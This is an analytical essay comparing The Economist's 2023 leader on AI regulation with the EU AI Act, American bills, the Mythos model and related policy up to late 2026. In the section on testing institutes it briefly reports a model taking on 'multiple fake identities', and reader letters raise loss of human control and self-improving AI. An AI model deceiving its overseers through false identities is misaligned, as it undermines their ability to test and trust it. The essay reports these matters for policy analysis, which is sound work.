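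Such a law stays useful for longer than a list of uses, but companies find it harder to predict, and it needs a regulator with enough expertise to use its discretion well. The Economist thought a dedicated regulator could wait. It did not say who would interpret the principles until then, or who would carry out the inspections.

The leader asked only for inspections and for firms to disclose how they trained, ran and monitored their systems. This was a sensible first step while experts disagreed about the danger. It would be far less burdensome than a halt, help with bias as well as loss of control, and give governments information that only the companies had. But on its own it would not let inspectors stop a release.

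The leader's later steps were conditional. Rules could become tighter "if needed", and a dedicated regulator might then be appropriate. Treaties like those on nuclear weapons might also be appropriate if plausible evidence of existential risk emerged. Governments could form a body modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, to watch for that evidence and to study AI safety and ethics, in which companies had too little incentive to invest. CERN is an odd choice for a monitor because it does research rather than inspections. A similar body for AI could employ its own scientists but would need separate legal powers to examine a model that a company kept private.

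### Why sorting by use did not fit

Regulators can sort products by use only if they can tell what each product is for. Marcus and Reuel described someone who gives ChatGPT a job candidate's entire file and asks for a judgment. They called this an "off-label" use, the term for prescribing a medicine for a condition it was not approved to treat. Hiring is one of the EU's high-risk uses, but OpenAI was selling a general chatbot that could also write wedding speeches. If the law treats the whole chatbot as high-risk, the stricter rules also cover the wedding speeches. If it doesn't, the duties fall on the employer, who can't see how the model works or what it learned from.

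The European Commission had drafted the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the EU then "scrambled to modify" it, according to CSIS. Negotiators added separate duties for general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The final Act, adopted in 2024, generally requires developers to document these models and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models, partly by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute suggested a similar threshold for its pause, but the Act requires tests above the threshold instead of imposing a ban.

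The change brought the law closer to The Economist's ideas about disclosure, but it also made the law more complicated because the old categories stayed. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for another year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Since August 2nd 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them and order companies to reduce risks. It can fine them up to €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The evaluators' access can extend to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever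 it is based.

The EU has meanwhile postponed many of the duties for high-risk uses. It published the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on July 24th 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The National Law Review reports that the law moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, from August 2026 to December 2nd 2027. Systems built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, have until August 2nd 2028. So by December 2026 the EU was enforcing the part of its law that most resembles The Economist's proposal, but much of the classification system that the newspaper had criticised had not yet taken effect.

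### Who would decide, and how quickly?

A plan to tighten the rules later requires somebody to decide when the evidence has become plausible. Experts may disagree, as the sceptics and worriers in the 2023 project did. Ball's question about who would decide when to end a pause also applies to The Economist's plan. Training would continue while people argued under that plan, whereas a pause would stop it. If the danger is real, a long argument would therefore be much more harmful under The Economist's plan.

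Government testing institutes are the most obvious judges. Britain, which had wanted no new regulator, now has an institute that tests advanced models. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) mentions the institute's report of an Anthropic model taking on "multiple fake identities". America has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Such institutes need enough staff to keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a required check before release would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. It adds that, because there are only about five leading laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

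America is also a good test of whether a government can adapt in time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill in cyber-security. After that, officials who had spent months dismissing worries about national security began to take them seriously, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). In July members of both parties proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would have required independent audits, incident reports and model cards (documents describing a model), according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These requirements were close to what The Economist had asked for three years earlier.

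*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by December 4th. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

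The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, is the strictest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also come closest to the pause proposed in 2023, by letting CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

None of these is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed. If Congress had passed it that day, they would have started in June 2028, more than five years after the leader, although an emergency power to halt models would take effect almost immediately. The EU took just as long to get from its first draft to enforceable powers over general-purpose models. The executive branch can act faster. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force gave leading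 developers until December 31st to hire outside safety auditors.

The Economist recognised that preparation takes time, and ended by saying that the time to start building foundations "is now". But the foundations it proposed included no power to stop a release, so a government that followed its advice and then found alarming evidence might have had to pass a law first.

International bodies have moved even more slowly. In July 2026, Chesterman and Hall were still calling for a global AI agency in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. They hoped that UN meetings in Geneva that week would begin to build one.

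| Proposal in spring 2023 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pause in training | No general halt; two members of Congress have announced a bill to ban superintelligence |
| Light touch (Britain) | Britain has added a government testing institute |
| Duties that rise with the risk of each use (EU) | Some bans apply; many high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Disclosure and inspection | EU has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2nd 2026; the FRONTIER Act is not law |
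| Pre-approval | The MONITOR Act would require it for advanced models, but is not law |
| Dedicated regulator | The EU's AI Office oversees general-purpose models; all three American proposals would create a regulator |
| International agency | Still a proposal |
| CERN-like monitor and nuclear-style treaty | National institutes test models; MIRI's treaty is only a proposal |

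## How the leader was received, and what the paper said by 2026

People argued about the pause letter for months, but few seem to have disputed The Economist's answer to it. Most who wrote about the leader in the spring of 2023 summarised or recommended it. The Living Library, a website that collects writing on governance, reprinted its opening without comment. Wladawsky-Berger quoted two passages, but did not mention that The Economist wanted inspections, and moved on to the essay in the same issue, which interested him more. The essay reminded him of a 2014 article in which Kevin Kelly predicted that AI would become a utility like electricity, "supremely boring" even as it transformed the economy.

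Carmona, writing for a research group at Mexico's national university, came closer to objecting. After a long summary, Carmona added that new laws could prevent dangers that were still speculative and that people seemed to be ridiculing. The Economist had said nobody should dismiss these dangers, but it discussed them under the heading "Extinction? Rebellion?", a pun on the name of a climate protest group, so the complaint about ridicule is understandable. Carmona cited the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 as evidence for state regulation, but the Soviet state built and ran the reactor as well as regulating it, so the disaster is a better argument for inspectors who are independent of whoever runs the plant.

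Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long newsletter about AI and fears that it could cause human extinction, repeated The Economist's question "How worried should you be?" without comment in *AI 9 the merge and the million tokens*. Elsewhere in the same issue, without mentioning The Economist, he attacked the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate, which lay behind the leader's remark about experts overstating risks.

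Mowshowitz's best point was that the 0.38% is a median, so it would be the same whether the most worried forecasters had said 2% or 50%. He argued that anyone who trusts the group should use the mean, which would be a lot higher. That makes sense if each forecaster is equally likely to be right, although a few wild answers can distort a mean. He was less convincing when he said that people who put the risk below 1% could not be very good at forecasting, since that assumes he already knows the answer.

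A commenter who had taken part in the tournament added that most people spent only a couple of hours on the subject, spread over months. The commenter thought many superforecasters assumed that reports of AI progress were still mostly hype, as earlier ones had been. This is one person's impression, but it would help explain why they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics so badly.

On the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* used the same figures to argue that everyone should revise their views on the risk. One reply gave the example of Samotsvety, a group with an excellent forecasting record, whose probabilities were much higher. This dispute was about the tournament and hardly counts as criticism of the leader.

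### The Mythos leader

Three years later, The Economist no longer thought that strict control of new models was an over-reaction. On April 7th 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which was so good at finding flaws in software that the company decided not to release it to the public. Instead, it gave Mythos to about 50 large firms so that they could strengthen their defences. Anthropic had plenty of customers who might have wanted the model; its annualised revenue had risen from $9bn at the end of 2025 to $30bn in April, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

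The Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) noted that some people doubted the model was so dangerous. But JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined the effort to fix the flaws the model had found. Jay Powell, the head of the Federal Reserve, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called an urgent meeting of bank leaders.

The Economist's leader *America wakes up to AI's dangerous power* (2026), headed "The Mythos moment" in print, appeared online on April 16th. It called a laissez-faire approach "no longer politically tenable or strategically wise". It said the models now threatened national security and voters were turning against AI. Seven in ten Americans thought AI would hurt job opportunities.

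The Economist did not think the government could simply take over the companies, because talented engineers could move to another firm and computing power was "a commodity". In 2023 it had listed computing power among the things people could deny to a rogue AI, but denying it is much harder if anyone can buy it. A government might still be able to watch the largest buyers, as the advisers to the United Nations had proposed, but the leader did not consider this.

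The Economist described a scheme in which trusted users would get a powerful model first. Anthropic had already given one to 50 firms, and OpenAI was doing the same with a group of vetted cyber-security professionals. Before a company could sell the model widely, the government could require the company to have it tested for different uses and certified by industry-led bodies. Companies could charge their few early customers more and use less of their scarce computing power. The government would avoid the long process of creating a regulator, and China would find the models harder to copy.

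The Economist then described "grave problems" with the scheme. Established AI companies would become more powerful, and firms without early access would repeatedly fall behind those that had it. The benefits of AI would spread more slowly. Companies would have strong reasons to lobby an administration that The Economist called the most openly corrupt in modern American history. It was also unclear how to make developers of open models follow the rules, though these developers were only months behind the leading companies.

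A lead of a few months helps more against some dangers than others. A bank with early access to Mythos can fix its weak points before attackers have anything as good. Protecting a population against a new virus takes much longer, and the leader counted biological hazards among the growing risks. It raised the question of what would happen if defences took a long time or were impossible to make, but did not answer it.

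The Economist also wrote that "AI safety cannot be secured nationally" and would eventually require international co-operation, starting with China. This is slightly at odds with its hope that limited release would stop China catching up, though America and the Soviet Union negotiated arms limits while competing.

### Objections from readers

The Michael Dukakis Institute's *America Wakes Up to AI's Dangerous Power* welcomed the leader as support for its long-standing views on AI. The letters page of May 2nd was more critical. In *AI and the associated risks are challenging policymakers to develop regulations quickly*, David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, praised the leader's account of AI policy but said the stakes were higher than it suggested. He thought phrases such as "AI-induced chaos" sugar-coated the possibility of humans losing control of AI entirely,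 and asked why the leader had left out the risk of extinction when The Economist had acknowledged it before.

One critic was right that the leader named hacking, biological hazards and scams but left out loss of control. However, his statement that "most experts" see a 5-10% chance of extinction or another catastrophe is imprecise, since only about half of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance at 5% or higher.

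Krueger also wrote that Anthropic had recently dropped a pledge not to release systems it believed could cause catastrophic harm. He said the company was handing over coding and AI research to systems like Mythos, hoping to start a loop in which AI systems keep improving themselves. Certification before sale would do little about this, because the research happens inside the company, possibly long before an outside tester sees the result. The Economist thought that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's boss, had "wisely" held Mythos back. Krueger thought nobody should be allowed to gamble with humanity's future, however wisely they had acted in one case.

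Two other readers wrote about who controls the technology. Michael Clements of the Business and Human Rights Centre complained that nobody mentioned the investors, who help decide which systems get built. Elliott Milstein thought the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a better comparison than Rockefeller and Ford, the industrialists in the leader. A government had controlled that project, and Milstein wanted governments to control AI too.

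### A safety-net before the evidence

In 2023 The Economist saw no sign of a sudden dislocation in job markets and recommended no preparations for one. In May 2026 it put jobs on its cover. In *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) it still found no evidence in the labour-market data that AI was destroying many jobs, and employment in rich countries was near a record high. But it said governments should start building a safety-net, because by the time they had "conclusive evidence" it would be too late.

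The models had changed more than the data. They could do much more complex coding than people had predicted a year earlier, and businesses were spending far more on them. The Economist now considered that machines might eventually leave people with too little worthwhile work, a possibility its earlier argument about jobs had left out. Humans could become uneconomical, "like horses in the age of the car", a line The Week quoted in *Who's afraid of AI?* Most or all income might then go to the owners of capital. The Economist thought this was a long way off, if it ever happened.

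The paper's more immediate worry was political. Perhaps 2m Americans lost their jobs to Chinese competition between 1999 and 2011, no more than are laid off in a typical month, yet the resulting anger helped to elect Donald Trump. The white-collar workers whom AI threatens have more influence than those factory workers had, so even a small number of lay-offs could cause a backlash.

The Economist opposed slowing the technology, whether through levies on data centres or through China's policy of urging companies to adopt AI without laying anyone off. It preferred taxes on land, natural resources and unusually high profits. It also supported wage insurance, which cushions the fall in income when a worker loses a job, and Danish-style help with finding and training for new work. In April it had wanted a tax system that "favours labour", but in May it listed higher taxes on capital and lower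 ones on labour among the ways of slowing change. Unlike a broader tax on capital, a tax on unusually high profits leaves the normal return on an investment alone, so it should discourage less investment.

One good reason for governments to prepare early for lost jobs but wait for evidence of extinction risk is that the jobs reforms would be worth having anyway. The Economist said they would make the economy fairer and more efficient "regardless of AI", whereas a pause would have large costs if the danger turned out to be imaginary. But it also argued that governments must act before the owners of AI become too powerful to tax. That reason for acting early applies at least as well to a machine that might become too powerful to switch off. The contrast with 2023 is also slightly smaller than it looks, because the earlier leader had asked for "plausible" evidence, a lower bar than conclusive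 evidence.

### The June restrictions

The Trump administration soon began to restrict models, but without a settled procedure. In mid-June Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, and the administration imposed export controls that initially restricted access only for non-Americans. Anthropic decided it could comply only by blocking everyone, and The Economist suspected that officials had known their order would amount to a ban. The administration then appeared to compel OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also very good at hacking. On June 30th the Commerce Department abruptly lifted the ban on Fable after Anthropic changed its safety protections.

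The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* responded to these events. The Nightly, an Australian news site, republished it in early July without saying whether it had run as a leader, though the piece argues for a policy, as leaders do. The Economist understood why the government wanted to act before a catastrophe, but called its efforts "a mess". It said officials seemed to be making up the rules as they went along and putting Americans' access ahead of everyone else's.

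The Economist argued that a lasting block on powerful models would not work, because China's best models were only months behind and most were open-weight, meaning anyone could run or modify them. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, already matched the best of the previous generation of American models. Chinese laboratories had fewer chips, and American ones were trying to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. These constraints might delay a Chinese equivalent of Mythos by months, or a year at most. America could ban Chinese models at home, but their makers would still have the Chinese market.

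The Economist also thought a lasting block would be harmful, because societies adapt better to gradual improvements than to one great jump. If regulators held back several generations of models, it argued, the few people with access would gain great power, and the eventual release would cause chaos. This is a strong argument against blocking releases while laboratories continue to train better models. It is weaker against the pause proposed in 2023, which would have stopped that training as well, so no unreleased models would have built up. However, chips and research ideas could still have accumulated during a long halt.

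The Economist wanted to formalise the emerging practice, with a period of evaluation followed by staggered release to trusted institutions. Elected leaders would decide how much risk to accept and then "stand back". Industry bodies would do the testing under government oversight, as they do in finance and electric power. For finance, it was presumably thinking of something like FINRA, which polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

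Separating political decisions from technical ones is sensible but difficult. A tester has to decide how long to spend trying to make a model misbehave, and what to conclude if it does so once in 10,000 attempts. Both are partly decisions about how much risk to accept.

In the article, The Economist also advised other countries to rely less on America, for instance by making sure their businesses could switch to non-American models in non-American data centres. It thought co-operation between America and its allies would be ideal but doubted that Trump would give up control of the best models.

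### How far the paper moved

In 2023 The Economist said the disaster scenarios required a leap from the technology of the time. By April 2026 it found the models "already alarmingly powerful" and thought governments had months to settle questions that had once taken them years or decades. But the danger it now considered close was people using AI for hacking, biological attacks or fraud. Neither the April 2026 leader nor the July article discussed an AI escaping human control, so they are not evidence that The Economist had changed its mind about extinction.

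The Economist changed its position on testing much more clearly. In 2023 it described strict tests and approval before release as part of an "even sterner approach" that other people wanted. By 2026 it was suggesting something similar for the most powerful models, with industry-led bodies doing most of the work. The earlier leader had pointed out that companies have a weak incentive to invest in safety. An industry body could easily share that weakness, so a lot depends on the government oversight that The Economist added in July. It had been willing to postpone a dedicated regulator in 2023, but creating one now looked too slow.

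The 2023 leader was vague about what should trigger stricter rules. In 2026 The Economist treated a demonstration of what Mythos could do as reason enough, before anyone had used it to cause a disaster. In 2023 it had made treaties conditional on evidence of existential risk. By 2026 it no longer set that condition for international co-operation, although it gave no date for it.

The Economist was less clear about what should happen when a model fails its tests. Under the April scheme, the developer could not sell the model widely until it had a certificate. In July the paper rejected a permanent block, partly because an open Chinese model with similar abilities would probably appear within a year. It did not say what a government should do if the model still could not pass by then.
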